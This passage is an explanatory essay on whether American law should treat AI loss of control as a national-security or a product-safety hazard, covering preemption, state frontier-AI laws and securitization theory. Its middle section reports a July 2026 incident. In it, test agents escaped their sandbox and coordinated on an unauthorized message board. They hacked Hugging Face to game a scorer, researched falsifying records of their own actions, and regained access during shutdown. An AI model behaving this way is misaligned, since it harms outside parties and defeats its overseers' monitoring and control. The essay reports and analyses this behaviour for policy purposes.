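# AI Loss of Control: National-Security Matter or Product-Safety Harm?

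## Why the legal category of an AI hazard matters

In AI policy, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of its developer or user, who cannot promptly stop or correct it. American law has no settled category for it. Some people treat it as a national-security matter, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. Others treat it as a product-safety harm, for which a manufacturer answers to regulators and juries. The category matters because national defense and foreign affairs belong to the federal government, while consumer protection, public safety and accident law have traditionally belonged to the states. Several state legislatures have already passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whether those laws survive may depend partly on how judges and members of Congress classify loss of control.

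### How the Constitution divides authority

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, which lawyers call enumerated powers. They include the powers to declare war, raise armies, and regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. Congress relies on the commerce power for most of its regulation of business, and that power is very wide but has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. The government had argued that guns in schools harm the national economy. According to Justia's *Federal Police Power*, the Court replied that accepting this argument would leave no line between what is national and what is local.

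States do not need the Constitution to list their powers. Under the Tenth Amendment, reprinted in the Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2017), the states or the people keep every power that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. The broadest of these is the police power, which has no federal equivalent. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a legal primer for members of Congress, describes it as the states' general power of governing, which includes regulating for public health, safety and welfare. States use it to punish street crime, run schools and zone land.

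On many subjects both governments may legislate, and then their laws can collide. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law is "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges in every state must follow it whatever their own state's law provides. Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law, and it takes three forms:

- Express preemption: Congress writes the displacement into a statute. Federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states to impose labeling requirements that add to or differ from the federal ones.
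- Field preemption: Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly, or the federal interest in it is so dominant, that courts infer no room for state rules, even helpful ones. In 1941 the Supreme Court set aside a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state, because Congress already had a complete registration scheme of its own.
- Conflict preemption: nobody can obey both laws at once, or the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court rejected a state-law claim over a car with no driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

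For each form of federal preemption, courts ask whether Congress intended to displace state law. Congress can also state that it intends to preserve state law by including a savings clause, which lists the state laws a federal statute leaves in force.

### From category to outcome

The dispute over AI depends on how people categorize the hazard. They infer from the category which level of government is responsible for it, and conclude from that whether a state statute, or a lawsuit under state law, can stand.

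The legal category of an AI hazard can support either federal or state regulation. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development, citing interstate commerce and national security, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. Treating the hazard as a safety matter can instead help the states. *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) considers the claim that New York's frontier AI law burdens interstate commerce too heavily to be constitutional. That claim relies on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there. Bullock points out that the Court in *Pike* set safety legislation apart as a field in which local regulation had long been proper. If New York's law is a safety law, that distinction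 favors the state.

Existing doctrine gives some support to the idea that a hazard's legal category affects which level of government can regulate it. Courts have often applied a presumption against preemption, assuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' historic police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". In *United States v. Locke* (2000), a case about state rules for oil tankers, the Supreme Court declined to apply that presumption because maritime commerce had a long history of federal regulation. So a judge who regards loss of control as a public-safety matter would probably begin by assuming that the state law stands, while one who regards it as a defense matter might not.

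How much this matters is uncertain. Adkins and colleagues found that the Supreme Court has invoked the presumption inconsistently, sometimes calling it a cornerstone and sometimes deciding preemption cases without mentioning it. The Court also appeared to retreat from *Locke* in a 2009 decision. Since 2016, several federal appeals courts have held that the presumption does not apply where Congress has written an express preemption clause. If they are right, the legal category matters much less once Congress has written such a clause.

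The legal category also matters more when Congress has not acted. If only the federal government can regulate loss of control and Congress has passed no law on it, a court that strikes down a state law leaves AI developers with no specific duty in its place. Some people may want that result. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, read the White House recommendations as suggesting that the administration would like Congress to ban state rules on AI development without writing federal ones.

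### Two questions, four combinations

The chain of reasoning conflates whether a hazard concerns security or safety with whether the federal government or a state has authority over it. All four combinations of answers exist, and none is unusual, so the first answer does not always determine the second.

| | Federal | State |
|---|---|---|
| Security | The armed forces, which Congress funds and the president commands | The state's National Guard, which the governor can call out for a riot or a disaster |
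| Safety | Vehicle standards, which a federal agency sets for every new car sold in the country | Product liability, under which an injured buyer sues the maker of a defective product |

The armed forces and product liability fit the usual division, in which defense is federal and safety is left to the states, but vehicle standards and the National Guard do not. Brakes and airbags are plainly safety matters, and the states license drivers and police the roads, yet Congress used its commerce power to put design standards for new cars under federal control. Under *Geier*, a federal standard can defeat a state lawsuit as well as a state regulation. National Guard units answer to the governor until the president calls them into federal service, so a state keeps an armed force for emergencies within its borders even though the Constitution gives national defense to Congress and the president.

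This leaves a gap in each side's argument. Someone who argues that loss of control is a security matter, and therefore federal, still has to show that a statute or the Constitution itself bars the states from acting, because federal responsibility for a subject does not by itself exclude them. Someone who argues that it is a safety matter, and therefore for the states, has to account for Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. AI companies offer the same model in every state at once, and even Bullock, who doubts most of the legal theories against state AI laws, thinks Congress could undoubtedly preempt some of those laws by statute.

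A single event can also fall under both categories. Suppose an AI agent escaped a company's test environment and damaged a hospital's computer network. The hospital would want compensation, which state courts routinely handle. Federal security agencies would want to know whether a hostile government could exploit the same weakness. The lawsuit and the security investigation could proceed at the same time unless a statute or a court required one to give way.

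### State laws, a failed moratorium and an executive order

The states legislated first. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York enacted the RAISE Act, and in 2026 the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315. All three require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. Meanwhile, opponents of state regulation had turned to Congress. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, sought a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of that year's budget bill. The moratorium would have covered nearly any state law limiting or regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Its supporters offered to shorten it to five years and tried to exempt child online safety laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted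 99–1 to remove it from the bill. Later that year Congress also left preemption out of the annual defense bill, and McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026) attributes the administration's next step to that omission.

That step was Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on December 11, 2025. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and deny the states that have them part of their federal broadband money, and he told his advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. None of this displaces a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, whereas an executive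 order is an instruction from the president to executive officials. A president can override state law by order only with authority from the Constitution or Congress, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) finds neither here. The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal rule. Bullock thought the threat to withhold money could influence state legislatures more than the lawsuits could.

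The order's reasons are mainly economic and political. It argues that fifty different sets of state rules burden start-ups, that some state laws push ideological bias into models, and that some apply beyond state borders. It mentions security only as a benefit of American leadership in AI. A leaked draft named California's SB 53 and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as speculation, but the signed version omits both passages. The order is the main federal move against state AI laws, and it takes no position on whether loss of control is a security matter.

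A year later, the order has put more pressure on states than it has changed the law. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law impliedly preempts statutes like Colorado's AI Act to the extent they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado had by then replaced its act with a milder one, before any court ruled on suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. It is hard to tell how much the suits influenced that change. The original act dealt with algorithmic discrimination, so even a ruling might have had little bearing on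 frontier models.

### Where federal legislation stands in December 2026

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general statute that displaces state AI laws or regulates frontier models in their place. The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA). It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in certain areas of catastrophic risk, although in November Trahan proposed letting more protective state laws stand.

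After the November elections, Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the result could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws. In September, however, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that a bill has to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so in practice a federal AI statute needs either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

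Some Democrats want to act on AI immediately. In a letter released on November 19, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked his party's Senate leadership for a "day-one plan" and a select committee on AI (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He listed cyber and biological risks as national security challenges. In a separate sentence, he proposed that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work, to keep them from advancing beyond human control. He did not classify that danger as a national security challenge or place it in any other category.

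## What loss of control means, and what happened in July 2026

People use the phrase "loss of control" for events of very different sizes, which is partly why the danger is hard to classify. The broad sense covers any case where the developer or user cannot promptly stop or correct the system. The International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by an international panel of experts, uses the phrase more narrowly, for cases where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. If engineers need a week to find and shut down a runaway agent, they have lost control in the broad sense but not in the narrow one, because they could still regain it.

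The experts group loss of control with malfunctions, separately from malicious uses such as cyberattacks, and Computer Weekly kept that grouping in its coverage. This gives only slight support to the view that loss of control is a safety problem, because the experts sorted risks by cause, not by which government should deal with them.

Loss of control overlaps with several other things that can go wrong with an AI system:

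- Misuse: a person directs the system to do harm and it complies. A thief who uses a model to break into a bank is in control of the model, and the police have someone to look for.
- Ordinary malfunction: the system does its task badly, for instance by recommending the wrong dose of a drug, but its operator can still correct it or switch it off.
- Misalignment: the system pursues aims that its developer or user did not intend. This can cause loss of control, but a misaligned model may also sit harmlessly in a secure laboratory until engineers retrain it. Control can fail without misalignment too. A trading agent might follow its instructions exactly, but so fast that nobody can intervene before it has done the damage.

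The boundaries are not sharp, because misuse can become loss of control. Someone could deliberately release a model with instructions to copy itself and resist shutdown, and then find that no one can control it any longer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case so far began as a routine test in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running its models through ExploitGym, 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked as agents, meaning they could run programs and take many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure what the models could do without them. It kept the agents in a test environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet and one another.

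The agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

OpenAI's account gives this order of events:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
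|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal OpenAI service. More notes follow, and the service becomes an unauthorized message board. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test need not stop. |
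| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity knocks out the internal service. OpenAI opens a security incident and rebuilds the service. |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests, and agents regain access to the internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
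| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role to the public. |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model. |

Hugging Face was the main victim. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the production servers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine, took working credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) adds that the agents reached one database and five customer datasets, which appeared to relate to benchmark material. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

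Others suffered smaller intrusions. The agents took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored stolen material in a user's account on another service, which OpenAI does not name. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. No physical injuries have been reported, so the known harm consists of exposed data, stolen credentials and the cost of cleaning up.

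The most commonly cited figures for the incident come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment apart from free use of its models, and focused on July 7 to 13. Their counts are estimates because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

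Hugging Face recovered a log of more than 17,000 events, and Dubach puts the total at about 17,600 actions. These are individual steps in one long intrusion. Another common figure, 17,000 attacks, wrongly counts each step as a separate attack.

### Misuse, malfunction or misalignment?

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The attack was therefore not misuse in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI may still have been careless.

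OpenAI describes the behavior as misaligned and explains it mainly by reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI emphasizes that agents looked for answers online. Wijk and colleagues think the attack had more to do with learning how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents could fool it. Either way, the agents sought a passing score by means their developer had not intended. They gained nothing from it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not include the check they were trying to get around.

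Early accounts made the event sound more innocent than later evidence did. In late July, Fortune (2026) described models that were just completing a task and did not know they were hacking. A Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's analysis told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) printed excerpts from the agents' written reasoning that are hard to reconcile with the claim that the models did not know they were hacking. One agent noted that it was attacking an unrelated company and that this was arguably unauthorized. Another held back for the same reasons, then continued after another agent posted a message telling it to go. A few refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

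Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does, but these excerpts include text about whether the agents should act as they did, which makes "ordinary malfunction" a poor description. People who call loss of control a product-safety harm usually have in mind something closer to a faulty brake, while those who call it a security matter are thinking of something closer to an intruder. The agents behaved like intruders, but they did so because of how a company had trained and tested its product.

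### Did OpenAI lose control?

Whether the events of July 2026 count as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI could have stopped the tests on any day that month, and it began shutting them down within hours of understanding the July 19 alert. By the Safety Report's standard, this was not loss of control, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control and did so.

The broad definition fits better. The agents regained internet access on July 8, and OpenAI did not connect them to the intrusion until July 20, four days after the victim had announced it. During that time the company had the power to stop them but did not know it needed to, so it could not stop them promptly. I would not put much weight on whether this was a failure of monitoring or of control, because control over a system that works faster than people can watch it consists largely of monitoring. There is substantial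 evidence for calling it a failure of monitoring. Staff saw warning signs in late May and late June, and OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Shutting down the agents also took more than a single command. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a related version of the research model on July 29.

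OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and wrote that the abilities of current models make "loss-of-control incidents" possible, but it did not plainly state that this incident was one.

In September, Defense One (2026) reported that the incident had been much more sophisticated than people first realized, and quoted Cotra's judgment that it was "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of unintended agent behavior. The same article refers to July breakouts involving Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which weakens any explanation based only on one company's mistakes. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators wrote that this might be the last major warning people get.

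### What the state laws define

California, New York and Illinois had written loss of control into law before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) uses the idea in two places, with different wording and very different thresholds.

Loss of control appears first in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

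The second place is the definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer has to report. One kind is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", so one injured person is enough. The other kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it leads to death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer.

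The act does not define "loss of control" or "evading", and the two do not obviously mean the same thing. "Evading" suggests that the model does something to get free, whereas a company could lose control of a model simply by failing to watch it. Read literally, the "or" in "developer or user" means the act also covers a model that ignores its user while its developer can still shut it down. Neither phrase depends on whether anyone can regain control, which is central to the Safety Report's definition.

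New York's legislature copied both definitions almost word for word into the amended RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds that a fall in share value is not property damage, so it does not count toward the $1 billion threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

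Illinois followed on July 6, two days before OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the main addition in SB 315 is a requirement that developers hire independent auditors. The act's definition of catastrophic risk also covers a model that evades its developer's or user's control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the definition has the same exceptions as the laws in California and New York. One exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

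The states differ more in their reporting rules:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; safety frameworks from January 2028 |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
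| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, the 24-hour warning goes to a suitable police or public-safety authority. The ordinary deadlines also start at different times. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the deadline can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which would make it harder for a company to wait until it finishes an internal investigation. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this rule for Illinois.

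### How the laws apply to the July attack

Only California's act was in force in July, and most of its definition of a critical safety incident does not fit what happened. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and nothing published suggests damage near $1 billion. An attack by hundreds of agents on another company can therefore fall outside the act's clause on loss of control.

The clause on deception is the most plausible route, though a lawyer could argue for or against applying it. It covers a frontier model that deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behavior, but ExploitGym tests hacking skill, not deception, so the exclusion may not apply. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions,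 and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts examined. But OpenAI found that the agents were trying to fool automatic graders, and saw little sign that they had tried to mislead human reviewers.

If the clause applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, the company had until August 4 to report it to California. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23. California exempts these reports from its public-records law, so an outsider cannot use a records request to find out whether OpenAI filed a report.

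Other duties in SB 53 fit the facts better than the incident definition does. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must comply with the safety framework it publishes. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the state a summary of its assessments of that risk, normally every three months. These duties apply even if no one has been injured, and they cover models the company never releases.

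### Accident statutes or security statutes?

On the whole, the three acts read like accident statutes. California put its act in the Business and Professions Code, and New York put its own in the General Business Law. The thresholds are measured in injuries and dollars, as in accident law. Both legislatures wrote that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", a phrase from negligence law. The strongest evidence is that the wording on loss of control applies even if no foreign government, terrorist or thief helped the model evade control.

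The same definitions also contain a good deal of security material. They list loss of control alongside weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect national security. The agencies that receive the reports are weaker evidence of a security focus. Illinois chose an agency with "Homeland Security" in its name, but emergency agencies deal with floods and earthquakes as well as attacks. New York chose the department that supervises banks and insurers.

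California's list separates a cyberattack without human oversight from a model evading its developer's control. The agents in the July attack did both at once, so the drafting does little to settle which kind of hazard it was. If the damage had been large enough, the state would not have needed to choose between the two, but a court asked whether the hazard belongs to the federal government might have to.

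California and New York both left a role for federal regulators. Each state's agency may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own rule if the federal one is at least about as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### How severe can it get?

The events that people call loss of control range from a nuisance to the end of civilization. A rough scale, with the definitions set against it, looks like this:

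| Severity | Example | Definition it meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One agent breaks into one website, and its developer finds out a few days later | The broad definition only |
| 2 | Hundreds of agents break into a company over several days, as in July 2026 | The broad definition, and possibly the states' clause on deception |
| 3 | A runaway agent disables a hospital's network and a patient is injured | A critical safety incident in California and New York |
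| 4 | A single incident seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property | A catastrophic risk that has come true |
| 5 | AI systems do widespread harm and nobody can shut them down | The Safety Report's definition as well |

The top step resembles Level 5 on a scale in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper by the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy think tank. At that level, corrective measures no longer work and the harm extends to people, the economy and national security.

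A single scale hides the fact that greater harm doesn't always mean a lower chance of recovery. An agent might destroy a billion dollars' worth of property in an hour and then stop for good. Another might copy itself across the internet, beyond anyone's reach, without having hurt anybody yet. The state laws measure harm, while the Safety Report measures the chance of recovery. So the second agent, arguably the more dangerous, might not have to be reported in California unless it had also deceived its developer.

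One legal category seems unlikely to suit every step. After a break-in at one website, the owner needs compensation and a repaired system. At the top of the scale, no company may be able to pay and no court may be able to order the systems to stop, and governments would probably treat the event as an emergency however the law classified it. People could reasonably agree that steps 1 to 3 are safety matters and step 5 is a security matter, but disagree about step 4.

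That compromise works only after an incident, when its severity is known. Safety frameworks and audits have to come earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for help with a test. If they had used the same abilities against a hospital, the incident could have moved from step 2 to step 3. To prevent the worst cases, a legislature has to regulate model development before anyone can tell which step a failure would reach.

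The think tank also expects loss of control to emerge gradually. This fits OpenAI's experience, in which almost eight weeks passed between the agents' first unauthorized internet access in May and the alert that exposed them. If larger failures develop in the same way, the early signs will look like minor software incidents. An agency responsible only for catastrophes would not hear about them unless someone else had a duty to report them.

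## What makes a danger a matter of national security

American law has no single definition of national security, and the phrase does not appear in the Constitution, which instead assigns particular powers. Besides the powers over war, armies and commerce mentioned earlier, Article I, section 8 lets Congress maintain a navy and call out the militia against insurrections and invasions. Article II makes the president commander in chief and lets him receive ambassadors and, with the Senate's consent, make treaties. Article I, section 10 bars states from making treaties and requires them to get Congress's consent to keep troops or warships in peacetime or to make agreements with foreign governments. They also need consent to go to war, unless they have been invaded or the danger is too imminent to wait.

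These clauses concern armies, enemies and foreign governments. The framers did not sort hazards by size or technology, so the text does not directly establish whether a runaway AI system or an epidemic is a matter of national security.

Congress has defined "national security" several times, each time for one purpose. The Classified Information Procedures Act (1980), which governs classified evidence in criminal trials, defines it as "the national defense and foreign relations of the United States". The statute on foreign takeovers of American companies defines it more broadly, to include homeland security and critical infrastructure. A third definition covers only a "national security system", which the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarizes as a federal information system that involves intelligence, cryptology, military command or weapons. If an AI agent disabled a private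 hospital's network, that would probably not concern national security under the first definition, but it might under the second. The network would not be a national security system under the third.

### The food and drug inspector

The Supreme Court considered how far the phrase "national security" reaches in *Cole v. Young* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1956). Kendrick Cole was an inspector for the Food and Drug Administration in New York. His department suspended him in November 1953, and later dismissed him, over alleged associations with Communists. It relied on a 1950 statute that let the heads of certain agencies suspend employees at once, and dismiss them without outside review, when they thought this necessary "in the interest of the national security". President Eisenhower had extended the statute to every other agency by executive order. As a veteran, Cole could otherwise have appealed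 his dismissal.

The Court ruled for Cole, six to three. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that Congress would hardly have listed particular agencies if it thought every government job affected national security. He also doubted that Congress meant to expose the whole civil service to such drastic powers. He therefore read "national security" to cover only activities that protect the nation from "internal subversion or foreign aggression", and not those that strengthen it only through the general welfare. The department had not determined that Cole's job involved such protective activities. Justice Tom Clark dissented, arguing that no one can know in advance which jobs are sensitive and that a janitor might matter as much to security as the most senior person in the building.

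Contaminated food can kill many people, so *Cole* is some evidence that danger to the public is not enough to make something a matter of national security. The evidence is limited because Harlan was interpreting one employment statute, and Congress remains free to use "national security" more broadly, as it did for foreign takeovers. His reasoning may matter more for AI than the result. He read the phrase narrowly partly because it gave officials unusual powers. A judge could take the same approach if a federal official argued that the word "security" removes a state's ordinary powers.

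### Five possible criteria

The legal texts leave a lot of room, and people who call a danger a national-security matter usually have at least one of these features in mind:

- Hostile adversary: a state, group or person intends the harm.
- Scale: the harm is large enough to threaten the country as a whole.
- Classified information: officials need secrets to understand the danger or counter it.
- Military or intelligence means: police, courts and regulators lack the tools to deal with it.
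- Effects abroad: the danger harms people in other countries, or relations with their governments.

The table applies them to four cases. Its steps come from the severity scale in the previous section, where step 4 is a single mass-casualty or billion-dollar incident and step 5 is widespread harm that nobody can stop.

| Criterion | Dam failure | Foreign cyberattack | Escaped model that no one directs | Escaped model that a foreign state exploits |
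|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile adversary | No | Yes | Not in the ordinary sense | Yes |
| Scale | Sometimes | Seldom | Arguably at step 4, clearly at step 5 | The same, but the state may make the harm worse |
| Classified information | No | Often, to identify the attacker | Probably only at step 5 | Often |
| Military or intelligence means | No | Often | Probably only at step 5 | Often |
| Effects abroad | Only near a border | Yes | Possible at any step | Yes |

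The scale of harm alone is a poor test of whether a danger is a matter of national security. In 1889 a dam above Johnstown, Pennsylvania, gave way, and the flood killed more than 2,200 people, nearly as many as the attack on Pearl Harbor. Only Pearl Harbor was a matter of national defense, because another country had attacked. Conversely, counterintelligence officers investigate a foreign spy who copies one company's designs, even though the spy injures nobody.

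Pandemics are the best reason to think that scale alone could sometimes make a danger a matter of national security. Presidents of both parties have included natural outbreaks in their national security strategies, although a virus has no intentions. Even with that label, governors and state health officials issued most of the orders that closed businesses and required masks during the COVID-19 pandemic.

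Whether a danger is a matter of national security has to depend on whether the response needs something that only armed forces or intelligence agencies can do, such as disabling a runaway model on servers in a country whose government refuses to help. The involvement of soldiers isn't enough, because they often help after floods too. The July 2026 intrusion required no such military or intelligence capability. Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI traced it to its own agents, apparently without any classified information.

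Effects abroad are too common to show much about whether a danger is a matter of national security. An AI agent that breaks into one website in Toronto has them, and so does an exported car with faulty brakes.

The fourth case is awkward because its category changes partway through. A model escapes by accident, and a week later a foreign intelligence service finds a copy and uses it. When the model escapes, nobody can know whether that will happen. The possibility gives federal agencies a reason to be involved, but it does not show that states should stay out. If it were reason enough for officials to treat every escape as a security matter from the start, they would have to treat any serious software flaw the same way, since a hostile government might exploit that too. Yet all fifty states have laws that require companies to report data breaches.

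So at the lower steps, a model that no one directs meets at most one of the five criteria, which is having effects abroad. At step 5 it probably meets every criterion but the first. At step 4 the answer depends on which criterion is used, because scale may be the only serious ground for calling the event a security matter, and *Cole* suggests that scale alone is not enough.

### Safety and security

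Engineers commonly use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. A dam needs both, so inspectors look for cracks and guards look for saboteurs. The methods differ because a saboteur, unlike water, searches for the weakest part of the wall. An engineer can estimate how often concrete fails, but that estimate is of little use against someone who has studied the dam's plans.

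Loss of control does not fit this division well. It can happen without any person meaning harm, which makes it a safety problem. But a capable model can look for weaknesses and change its approach when one route fails, as the agents in July did, so defenders have to plan for it much as they would for an intruder. The model is also inside the organization it threatens, so the closest comparison in ordinary security work may be a disloyal employee. These similarities don't make the model a hostile adversary under the first criterion. Governments use diplomacy, deterrence and retaliation against adversaries, but none of these has an obvious use against a model that is trying to pass a test.

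The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI security more simply. It gives encoding alignment with human values as an example of safety, and protecting AI from external threats such as cyberattacks as an example of security. By that usage, the escape of a misaligned model is a safety failure, while the theft of a model is a security failure.

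### What the label does

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe how people come to treat an issue as a security threat, a process they call securitization. In their account, someone with standing, usually a political leader, presents the issue as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as the state. This is only a "securitizing move" until the relevant audience accepts it. If the audience does, the leader can take emergency measures that normal politics would not permit, including secrecy and the suspension of ordinary rules. Calling something a security threat can therefore move authority from one set of people to another. The three scholars generally preferred to keep issues in normal politics, where people can argue over them openly.

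In the American debate over AI, authority could shift both from the states to the federal government and from civilian regulators to defense and intelligence agencies. The theory predicts that people who want either shift will have a reason to use the word.

In 2025 both Britain and the United States dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which tests frontier models.

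Britain's choice of name fits the theory fairly well, but the institute stayed in the same civilian department and gained no emergency powers. It also kept working on loss of control, and in July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million for research on preventing misalignment. The American case fits less well. The new name does not contain the word "security", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that others had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He came close to making the securitization argument against his predecessors, although he also gave the renamed center national-security work.

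The label is sometimes correct, and authority should shift when an official calls an approaching army a security threat. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set aside whether a threat is real, so their theory explains what the label does but doesn't help anyone decide whether to use it. Later scholars have tried to fill this gap. Rita Floyd, in *The Morality of Security* (2019), argues that securitization can be justified, but only where there is an objective existential threat. By that standard, only the most severe cases of loss of control could qualify. A break-in at one website would not justify emergency powers, but systems that nobody could shut down might well.

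### Which AI hazards federal officials treat as security matters

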